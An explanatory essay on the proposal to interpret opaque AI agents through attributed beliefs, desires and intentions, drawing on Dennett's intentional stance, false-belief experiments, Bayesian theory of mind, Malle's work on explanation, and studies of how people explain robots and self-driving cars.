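# Attributing beliefs and desires to AI agents so that people can follow their decisions

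## What is the proposal to read AI agents in terms of beliefs and desires?

People explain what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. For example, someone might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Some researchers propose explaining AI agents in the same way when the agents' workings are hidden or too complex to follow. They expect this to make an agent's decisions easier to understand, its behaviour easier to check against ethical constraints, and its next actions easier to predict.

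In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers use as a test environment, two agents share a small kitchen and have to deliver as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. A soup needs three onions in a pot, time to cook, and a dish to carry it in. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Suppose that a neural network trained by trial and error chooses one agent's moves, and that this agent picks up an onion. A mechanical explanation is that the network took in numbers describing the kitchen, multiplied and added them through several layers, and produced a probability for each of the six actions, with "interact" the most probable. This may be true, but it doesn't help most people understand the decision. A shorter explanation, in terms of belief and desire, is that the agent fetches an onion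 because it believes the pot still has room and it wants soup. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that people who watch a reasonably competent agent tend to talk this way without prompting.

### The terms

An agent is an actor that senses its environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule, written down or learned, that gives P(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In the kitchen, a policy might make "interact" very likely when the agent faces the onions with empty hands and very unlikely when its hands are full.

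An agent is opaque when outsiders cannot inspect its policy, or when they can inspect it but still cannot understand it. A company could solve the first problem by publishing its network, but the second would remain because readers would see a very long list of numbers.

A belief is what an agent takes to be the case, rightly or wrongly. If the other cook has just filled the pot and our agent has not registered it, an observer has to predict the agent's next move from its false belief that the pot is not full. (Psychologists test whether people can do this with false-belief tasks.) A desire is an outcome or action that an agent is disposed to bring about. An intention is a desire that the agent has committed itself to fulfilling and that guides its present actions. For example, an agent may be disposed both to fetch onions and to deliver soup, while only one of these desires guides its present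 actions. These definitions do not presuppose that the agent is conscious.

### Whose theory of whose mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) divide it into two parts, making sense of observable behaviour and doing so by reasoning about mental states that cannot be observed. The term was first used in the study of how people and other animals understand each other, but people also attribute mental states to robots. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists experiments in which people ascribed intelligence, emotional states, an age and even membership of a social group to robots based on how the robots looked and moved.

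A theory of mind has an owner, which does the interpreting, and a target, whose mind is interpreted. Most research on "theory of mind in AI" makes the machine the owner. Van der Meulen and colleagues, for example, discuss a hypothetical healthcare robot that has to work out what a patient wants. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) say their workshop series aims to understand what it would take to build artificial agents that can reason about minds, and most of the papers they collect share that aim. In one, the owner is SAMI, a program that introduces students on an online computing degree to each other, and the target is a student. The student writes "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul", and SAMI records Seoul as the student's present home. When the student objects, SAMI revises its picture of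 the student.

In this proposal, the human interprets the AI agent, rather than the reverse. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, distinguish the two directions by labelling every message in a conversation for four possible attributions: user to self, assistant to self, user to assistant, and assistant to user. They simulated thousands of conversations, with language models playing the users, and about 34% of the user messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. The coding rules were also broad enough to count a user asking "What do you think?" as an attribution.

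People readily attribute minds to machines out of habit, whether or not it does them any good. Yan and colleagues note that users who see a mind in an assistant are more likely to rely on it too much. The proposal's defenders instead want a method for making such attributions deliberately, to aid understanding, and for checking them.

### The argument of 2024

Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024), in *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, start from trust. People who depend on an AI system in a hospital or a car need to be able to predict and comprehend what it does, and a good record of accuracy does not settle whether the system also keeps to ethical guidelines. Sometimes one can look inside the agent and find an intelligible model of the world, or the reward function that shaped its training. In that case, they think, explaining its actions should be simple.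 (This is a little quick. A reward function records what the training rewarded, and an agent may have learned to pursue something else.)

With an opaque agent that route is closed, and they list five obstacles:

- the internal mechanisms are inaccessible;
- the decision process may be very complex;
- the environment may keep changing;
- ethical guidelines need consideration;
- explanations have to be of a kind that people find desirable.

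The argument depends largely on the last item. People who ask why an agent did something usually want its reasons rather than an account of how it operates. Those reasons tend to span many actions. For example, picking up an onion looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know the agent is making soup. A good explanation therefore has to mention the agent's goals. But an opaque agent's goals are either inaccessible or stored in a form that nobody can read, so explaining its actions requires inferring those goals by watching it act in its environment.

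Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using theory of mind, which here means interpreting an agent's behaviour through beliefs and desires. They think this might give people a more natural way to reduce the complexity of the decision, or of the relation between the agent and its surroundings. They add that it should make it easier to check an agent against ethical constraints. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that many human rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which a record of movements does not include.

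Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does not slow down enough in a busy area. An observer may conclude that the car puts speed before safety, and so identify a possible conflict between its values and those of the people around it. But if the car had failed to register the pedestrians, the same movements would point to a false belief, and engineers would need to repair its perception, not change its priorities. The researchers also acknowledge that people with different values and cultural backgrounds may read different intentions into the same behaviour.

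Attributing beliefs and desires to AI agents should help people anticipate what the agents will do. For example, someone who can infer what a car intends can foresee at least part of its path. People and machines that work together can also adjust their expectations of each other.

The paper words its claims cautiously ("might", "should"), and the limited evidence warrants that caution. To support the gains in simplicity and ethical checking, it cites research on how people interpret other people, and BDI agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. This support is indirect, because an opaque agent is neither a person nor a program of that sort. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and it describes recovering an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone as an uncertain prospect.

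### Why add intentions?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think that beliefs and desires are not enough, and they appeal to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that explaining rational behaviour also requires intentions. If the onion agent wants both to fetch onions and to deliver soup, an observer cannot tell from its desires alone which it will do. Knowing its intention helps because an intention involves committing to one goal and keeping to it over a stretch of time. An intention can therefore explain a series of small actions that would otherwise each need a separate explanation, and it lets an observer predict further ahead than the next step.

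Intentions also help to keep explanations short. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues borrow a principle from Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In their example, an agent moves up and, when asked why, answers that it wanted a sponge. That is enough for many listeners. If a listener asks what moving up has to do with sponges, the agent answers that it believes the sponges are up there. If the listener then asks why it believes this, the agent answers that it sees a sponge in the upper part of its visual input. The explanation goes from a desire to a belief to a perception, and ends when the listener has no more questions. The agent can also give a more general reason for moving up, such as that it wanted to clean something.

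The example is attractive, but it makes the task look a bit too easy because the agent explains itself. An opaque agent may be unable to do so, and somebody else then has to infer each link in the explanation. Any of these inferences could be mistaken, and a wrong guess about the sponge would sound as natural as a right one.

### What kind of claim is this?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that AI systems do not have beliefs, desires or intentions, because they have no consciousness or subjective experience. The same paper recommends explaining AI systems by their intentions, which is consistent if the recommendation is about usefulness. People would treat the agent as if it had these states and see whether this helps them understand and predict it. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make this explicit by treating a desire as a human observer's hypothesis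 about the agent's behaviour, which the behaviour may or may not support. They warn that such interpretation can be inaccurate and can lead to self-deception, especially when the observer has seen only a few episodes, and they ask for systematic checks over many.

The claim that AI agents lack beliefs and desires is open to dispute, since *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that agents built on language models would have both under a wide range of philosophical accounts. But attributing beliefs and desires to agents could help people follow their decisions whether or not that dispute is settled.

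The proposal also has a long history in AI. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know and most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely. He saw a use for it even when one has a program's complete text. The program's state at a given moment may be impossible to observe directly, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and the beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code. His best example is a shared computer that will not run somebody's program. The system may believe that the user does not want to run, has just run, or has exhausted their quota. A repairer can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of the system's internals.

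### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea its standard form. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. He describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's move by using the laws of nature to trace the input's effects through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and works out the move by following the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, from which one predicts the move that would be most rational given the goals of chess and the information the computer has.

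Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns this into a recipe for predicting any system:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, from the same considerations, what desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

To work out a system's beliefs, one starts with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose. For example, if you offer a chess computer a knight, Dennett says it will decline because it knows that taking the knight would open a line of play in which it loses a rook, and it does not want that. Often this method will not single out one move, but it may still narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps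 half a dozen worth considering, which helps an opponent who has to reply.

Dennett also describes how the recipe can fail. The observer may be wrong about the system's goals or information, or several actions may be equally reasonable. A design flaw may keep the system from acting rationally. The observer may also be worse than the machine at working out the best move. This last problem matters more now than it did in 1971, because chess programs now beat every human player. An observer can be right that a program wants to win and still be unable to predict its next move.

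These calculations give the same predictions whether the computer "really" has beliefs or just stores information. In *True Believers*, Dennett goes further and holds that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable in this way. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would have to reject that, but they can accept his other point, that we are free to adopt the stance or not, while whether it works is an objective matter. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett for AI safety researchers, recommends asking how useful it is to model a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one.

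Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat is hardly useful at all. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a thermostat that closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. McCarthy allows a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, but concedes that the intellectual benefit is modest. Anyone who understands the mechanism can already predict everything the thermostat will do. Dennett's lectern is a more extreme case. We could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

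Bennett suggests that saying an animal wants food is useful because it shows what many different episodes of behavior have in common. The animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory cues, and a description of its physiology would probably not show what connects them. A single thermostat's behavior has no such variety. McCarthy does find some use in attributing beliefs to thermostats as a class, since they measure temperature by different mechanisms while the beliefs one would ascribe to them stay much the same.

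### The three gains as claims to test

The lectern example shows that an attribution can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and add nothing. Anyone testing the proposal therefore needs to compare each expected gain with what people could manage without the attribution.

1. People who receive an explanation in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions can say more accurately why an agent acted as it did, or can do so with less effort, than people who receive a description of its mechanism or no explanation. Feeling that one understands is not enough, because a false explanation can produce the same feeling.
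2. Checkers who know what beliefs, desires and intentions an agent's behaviour supports find more breaches of a stated ethical constraint, without raising more false alarms, than checkers who see only its actions and their results.
3. Observers who attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to an agent predict its actions in new situations better than observers who extrapolate from a record of what it did before. If the record does just as well, the attributions have contributed nothing to the forecast, however natural they sound.

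## How do people infer one another's beliefs and desires?

Other people are opaque too, since we cannot inspect their minds. Yet a passer-by can usually tell that a man patting his pockets outside a front door wants to get in and thinks he has his keys. Psychologists have studied this skill for almost fifty years, and researchers who want to interpret AI agents in the same way take their vocabulary and much of their optimism from that work.

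### Sarah and the bananas

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because people cannot observe mental states directly but can use them to predict what others will do.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four short videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for instance, hung from the ceiling. Her trainer paused each tape, gave her two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the problem in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box that stood in the way.

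Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered simpler explanations. She could not have been matching objects, because the same objects appeared in every scene. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do in the actor's place.

To test the last possibility, they filmed the same problems with two actors, a trainer Sarah was fond of and a man she was not, and added photographs of mishaps. She chose the solution eight times out of eight for the trainer and twice out of eight for the other man. Her choices therefore depended on who was acting, but this does little to show that she was predicting behaviour, since she may have wanted to see the man put his foot through a box without expecting him to do it. A more relevant test examined whether Sarah expected a child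 to know less than an adult. She saw an adult and a four-year-old girl attempt the same six tasks, and chose the correct outcome five times out of six for each of them. Premack and Woodruff called this result indeterminate, partly because children of about that age can do all six tasks.

Several philosophers, including Dennett, objected that Sarah may have ignored the actor's mind. As The Open University explains the objection, a chimpanzee probably wants the banana too, so she can solve the problem for herself and pick the picture of her own solution. To show that an observer is reasoning about someone else's mind, an experimenter needs a case where the observer and the other person believe or want different things.

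### Why a false belief is the telling case

Suppose Anna knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees Ben looking for food. She may expect him to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what he believes. Bloom and German (2000) use a case like this to restate another of Dennett's points, that one can often predict people's actions from the state of the world. Predictions based on Ben's beliefs and predictions based on the facts agree as long as his beliefs are true, but differ when he is wrong.

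According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists at first answered Premack and Woodruff's question with "no" and shelved it, but it led child psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind. (Later experimenters found good evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want and can see. Whether they understand false beliefs is less clear.)

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the standard test in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. A child who answers from where the chocolate actually is will point to the drawer, while a child who answers from Maxi's belief will point to the cupboard.

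Wimmer and Perner told children two stories of this kind. According to the summary reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory does not explain most of the errors. When the four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of cases.

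In a less well-known continuation of the stories, the main character wants either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead a rival. Maxi believes the chocolate is in the cupboard, so to mislead the rival he would name the drawer, which is where the chocolate actually is. Children who had understood the false belief worked this out 85% of the time. To do so, they had to understand how Maxi's belief and desire combine, because the same desire to deceive would produce a different action if he believed something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists an appreciation of how mental states relate to one another among the minimal requirements for reading minds.

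Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a shorter version in 1985. In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally would look for it, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome said the basket, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. All the children could say where the marble really was and where it had been first. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the others, so the researchers concluded that their difficulty was specifically with beliefs. Many people now dispute the wider account of autism that grew out of this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neurodiversity advocates reject the language of deficits.

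Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments that add a third box to the test. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green box, and the red box stays empty. Young children choose blue half the time and red half the time. William Fabricius, one of the researchers, argues that four- and five-year-olds can therefore pass the usual test without understanding that Maxi has a false belief. They might, for example, assume that anyone who did not see the move will get the answer wrong. With only two boxes, that rule always gives the right answer. Anyone who tests whether people understand an AI agent's beliefs could make the same mistake by offering them only two possible actions.

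### Planning in reverse

In false-belief tasks, children are told what Maxi saw and know that he wants his chocolate. But observers usually have to infer both a person's beliefs and desires from their actions. Chris Baker and colleagues proposed an account of how they do this, known as Bayesian theory of mind, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

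Their idea is that observers have a rough model of how people plan. Given certain beliefs and desires, a person will probably take actions that serve those desires at a reasonable cost in effort. An observer who sees the actions can run this model in reverse and ask which beliefs and desires would have made them likely:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

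The last term, the prior, is how plausible a combination of belief and desire was before the person did anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the person's actions would be given that belief and desire. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for every combination and then scales the results to add up to 1. The model assumes that planning is only roughly rational. Better actions are more probable, but some poor ones are still possible, so a single odd step doesn't rule out any combination.

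Baker and colleagues tested this with animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one spot from where the student starts. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes far enough round the building to see a Lebanese truck in the other spot, and then turns back to the Korean one. Most people who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the hidden spot, even though no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

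Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the hidden spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of their model and three simpler ones. The first simpler model assumed that the student knew from the start where every truck was. It has trouble explaining why the student walked round the building, since a student who knew that only a Lebanese truck was there would have no reason to go and come back. The second left out the effort of walking. The third attributed no mental states and used features of the student's movement instead. The full model's ratings of desire correlated with the participants' average ratings at above 0.9, and its ratings of belief correlated somewhat less strongly. No simpler model matched both sets of judgements as closely.

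These results are good evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they do not show how often people are right, because the student was a figure on a screen with no real lunch preferences to compare with people's answers.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that the student's favourite is either Korean or Mexican food, and that we consider these equally likely. A student who prefers Korean food has little reason to walk past the Korean truck to check the hidden spot, so we give this a probability of 0.05. For a student who prefers Mexican food, we give it 0.8. The student walks past, and the probability of a preference for Mexican food becomes

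(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94

The action was sixteen times as likely under the other preference as under a preference for Korean food, and that ratio determines how much the action changes the odds between them. If we had started out thinking that a preference for Korean food was ten times as likely, the same walk would have raised the probability of the other preference only to about 0.62.

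In using the figure of 0.8, we assumed that the student thinks the Mexican truck could well be behind the building. If we are unsure about that too, we have to consider four combinations of desire and belief, each with a prior of 0.25. Someone who wants Mexican food but doubts that the truck is there probably won't look, so we might give the walk a probability of 0.1 in that case.

| Favourite | Expects the Mexican truck behind the building? | Probability of walking past | Probability afterwards |
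|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Yes | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Mexican | No | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Korean | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Korean | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The walk has now told us about a desire and a belief at once. The probability that the student prefers Mexican food has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the student expected to find the truck has risen from 0.5 to 0.85. Neither conclusion stands alone, however. If we later learned that the student had expected to find nothing there, we would have to lower our confidence about the food as well. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to make inferences of this kind, with mixed success.)

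### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

Bayesian theory of mind describes how observers infer beliefs and desires. The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied what people then say when asked why someone did something. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) reports that they first decide whether the behaviour was intentional. They judge it intentional only if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the skill to do it, and was aware of doing it. They explain behaviour they judge unintentional much as they would explain a physical event. Across 20 behaviours, ratings of how intentional each one was predicted which kind of explanation people gave, with a correlation of at least 0.9.

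The same words can explain a choice or a feeling that the person didn't choose. Malle, Knobe and Nelson give an example in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*: Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Her desire was her reason for choosing to study, but it made her nervous without her choosing to be.

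People explain intentional actions in three ways:

- Reasons are the beliefs and desires in the light of which the person decided to act. "Why did she rush off? She thought she was late for her class."
- The causal history of reasons covers whatever lies behind those beliefs and desires, such as upbringing, culture, personality or mood. "Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly."
- Enabling factors explain how the person managed to do what they intended. "She hit her free throws because she had practiced them all week."

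Malle estimates that reasons account for about 80% of explanations of intentional actions. Reasons differ from other explanations because people assume that the person acting was aware of the reason and that it made the action sensible from that person's point of view. Someone can say that a woman rushed off because she thought she was late without agreeing that she was late. Saying that Anne invited Ben because she is friendly does not give a reason, since Anne did not think to herself that she was friendly and should therefore invite him. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, show how one action can attract both kinds of explanation. A student might give a reason for cleaning her desk by saying she thought it would help her study, or explain it without a reason by saying that she is compulsively neat or that her parents always made her keep things organised.

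Malle's categories help to sort explanations of AI agents, which often mix causal history, enabling factors and reasons. When the kitchen agent picks up an onion, the causal history includes its developers rewarding it for every soup it delivered. The clear path to the onions is an enabling factor. A reason would be that the agent wanted soup and believed the pot had room. Even a completely accurate account of the training might not help an observer predict what the agent will do when it is wrong about whether the pot has room.

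Reasons are also what outside observers are least likely to know. Knobe and Malle argue that people almost always believe they know why they themselves acted, while someone watching may have no idea and has to fall back on another kind of explanation. In six studies, Malle and colleagues found support for the differences they had predicted between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. Observers of a person can at least ask. With an opaque agent that cannot report its reasons, everyone is an observer, so we might expect people to talk about how the agent was built or what sort of system it is. (How people in fact explain robots and cars is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

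Peter Carruthers argues that beliefs and desires do a poor job of explaining human habits, fast skilled movements and many emotional reactions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in 2025. This matters for AI because a trained policy that turns each situation directly into an action may be more like a habit than a deliberate decision.

### What people take for granted about each other

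People are good at inferring one another's beliefs and desires partly because they are so alike. Malle notes that they expect other minds to work roughly as their own do, and use their own minds to simulate them. Another chapter by Malle, *Three Puzzles of Mindreading* (2005), describes how much effort this saves. A speaker can often use her own knowledge as a guide to what the listener knows, or rely on knowledge that everyone in the community shares. This shortcut sometimes fails even between humans. For example, a man may refer to his wife as Lara because the name is so familiar to him, forgetting that his listener has never heard it. With a machine, at least three of the assumptions behind the shortcut can fail.

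One assumption we make is that other people have much the same senses as we do. Maxi was out of the room when his mother moved the chocolate, so we know he did not see her do it. We can also follow people's eyes and tell roughly what they have noticed. But a robot with a laser scanner may detect what is directly behind it and miss a glass door in front of it. If the student on the campus were a delivery robot with a live feed of where the trucks had parked, it would not need to walk round the building to find out, so we would need another explanation for its walk.

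People also share needs, so the observers in the food-truck experiment knew without being told that students get hungry and don't like to walk further than they have to. The detour was informative because it took effort. An agent whose training never penalised wasted steps may take a detour for no reason. Suppose a patrol robot checks the hidden spot on 80% of its rounds, whatever it is looking for. The likelihood is then 0.8 under both hypotheses, and the calculation that gave 0.94 gives 0.5. An observer who still uses the human figures will be confident without grounds.

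Finally, people tend to make similar errors. They miss things when they are away or distracted, they forget, and they confuse things that look alike. This is why a six-year-old can predict exactly what mistake Maxi will make. A car's vision system, however, may misread a stop sign because of a few stickers on it, an error that a human driver would neither make nor think to attribute to another driver. Our prior P(belief, desire) comes from dealing with people and gives such a belief almost no weight, so we are likely to explain the car's failure to stop by a strange desire instead.

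Some of the cues people use with one another also apply to AI agents. Malle lists several by which infants tell intentional from unintentional behaviour before they can attribute any mental states. Facial expressions and an "oops" are of little use with a machine that has no face, but infants also notice when somebody whose way is blocked tries another route to the same object, and an observer can look for that in any agent. People also don't have to rely on their own minds for everything. Malle points out that long-term couples learn in which situations the other person does not want or feel what they would. An observer who has watched a machine for long enough could similarly learn its peculiarities and estimate the likelihoods from its record rather than from human habits.

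## Do people explain machines in terms of beliefs and desires?

People often explain the behavior of robots and self-driving cars by their goals, in much the same words they use for each other. They do this less consistently for machines than for people, and how often they do it depends partly on which explanations the researchers offer them. Most of the experiments record which explanations people give or prefer, and few check whether those explanations are true.

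### Ellis in the kitchen

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) directly compared explanations of human and robot behavior. They showed 90 university students eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43, but the captions were the same. The pictures included Ellis mopping the floor, burning a cake, and lying about having cooked the dinner.

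The students rated each behaviour from 1 to 7 for how intentional it was and how far Ellis controlled it. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and a personality trait. Intentionality ratings averaged 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot. Students thought the human had slightly more control (4.61 against 4.08), and the gap was widest for lying and being happy.

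Students also rated the seven causes similarly for the human and the robot. Of the twelve significant differences, nine concerned goals or personality. Students found personality a less plausible cause of the robot's behaviour than of the human's, perhaps partly because they were reluctant to say that a robot has one. They found a goal a more plausible cause of the robot's mishaps than of the human's. For the burned cake, they rated a goal 2.3 for the robot and 1.4 for the human. Both ratings are low, but students were slightly more willing to suspect the robot of burning the cake on purpose.

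Some of the interpretation was already in the captions. If students accepted that Ellis lied, they also accepted that Ellis meant to deceive somebody. None of the seven causes was a program or a faulty part, so students who thought of the robot as a machine had no clear way to say so.

### Curiosity or calibration?

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) made 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot, and showed them to 106 Italian speakers. Under each story was a slider between two explanations, one referring to a mental state, such as curiosity or a desire, and the other to something mechanical, such as calibration. A score of 0 meant that the participant fully preferred the mechanical explanation, and 100 meant that they fully preferred the mental one.

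The average was 40.73, so people leaned towards the mechanical explanations. But the averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. People differed too. Among the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. They also tended to push the slider towards one end instead of leaving it near the middle, which suggests that they usually settled on one kind of explanation for each story.

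Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take Dennett's intentional stance towards a robot. Their finding that the average score was reliably above zero is weak evidence for this, because it would be true even if people had moved the slider only slightly away from the mechanical end. The variation between stories is better evidence, since participants gave the same robot a mostly mental explanation in some stories and a mostly mechanical one in others.

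The presence of people in a story may have affected the scores. The 13 stories that showed the robot with at least one person averaged about 50, while the other 21 averaged about 35. Marchesi and colleagues looked for a common factor behind the answers and concluded that the presence of people was not one. The gap between the averages is still large, although other differences between the stories could explain it. The gap is also consistent with a 2022 review of 155 studies, in which Sam Thellman, Maartje de Graaf and Tom Ziemke found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, and that this pattern seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially.

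Marchesi and colleagues could not measure how iCub compared with a human. When they tried the task with a human actor, participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors, and some experienced the actor as robotic. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (Wykowska, 2020) describes other experiments that made the comparison. In one, brain areas involved in thinking about other minds responded when people interacted with a human partner but not when they interacted with a machine. In another, people ascribed intentions to humans significantly more often than to a robot or a computer. Wykowska calls the overall results mixed and suggests that they may differ because researchers measure the intentional stance in different ways.

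De Graaf and Malle (2019) found that people explaining behavior in their own words use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans. These include reasons, which Malle had found to dominate explanations of human action. The explanations for robots and humans differed more subtly, in how often people used each kind and how they phrased it.

Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, point out that speakers can state a reason with or without a word that marks it as a mental state. For example, someone might say that a robot stopped because it thought a child was in the way, or because a child was in the way. Both sentences give the robot's reason, but only the first can be true if there was no child.

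### Explaining a self-driving car

The largest of these studies on explanation, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people prefer teleological explanations, which explain an action by the goal it serves. The researchers made 14 animated traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

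In the first part of the study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven scenes and explained what the blue car did. The researchers told half of them that it was a self-driving car and called it just a "car" for the others. After each scene, participants responded to four prompts:

- The descriptive prompt asked them to describe the car's actions.
- The teleological prompt asked why the car took these actions, and not others, to reach its goal.
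- The mechanistic prompt asked how the car was influenced to take these actions.
- The counterfactual prompt asked what changes to the scene would make the car act differently.

People often mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 responses to the descriptive prompt, 138 (38%) contained phrases that the researchers took as signs of a purpose, such as "in order to". This count is probably too high, because the phrases included "have to" and "need to", which can describe an obstacle rather than a goal, as in "the car had to stop".

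In the second part, 382 other people rated the explanations but not the plain descriptions. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it, so each of the 986 explanations received five to seven ratings. Raters scored how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the three scores to measure quality. Raters also judged how much each explanation concerned the car's "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)", the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws.

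Here are a good and a bad response to each prompt for the scene with the right turn, with their quality scores:

| Prompt | Rated highly | Rated poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | It acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | Two pedestrians waiting to cross, and the sharp turn, made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
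| Counterfactual | Without the pedestrians, it could have sped up straight away (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit people (2.13) |

On average, responses to the teleological and mechanistic prompts both scored higher than responses to the counterfactual one, by about the same small margin. Asking for the car's purpose therefore did not produce explanations that people liked better than asking what had influenced it. The prompts did not cleanly separate purpose from influences, since 73% of the explanations contained at least two of the kinds of content the researchers were looking for.

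The better evidence for teleology comes from the raters' judgements of what each explanation contained. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality, whichever prompt had produced it. This perceived teleology predicted quality better than anything else the researchers measured. When they removed one feature at a time from their statistical model, removing perceived teleology worsened the fit much more than removing either of the mechanistic features.

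Earlier studies had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations. In one, participants saw a simple program's decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. They found it more satisfying to hear that the person would have been under the limit after three drinks than to hear that five drinks had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a car as an agent with goals, but don't need to see a program that applies one rule that way.

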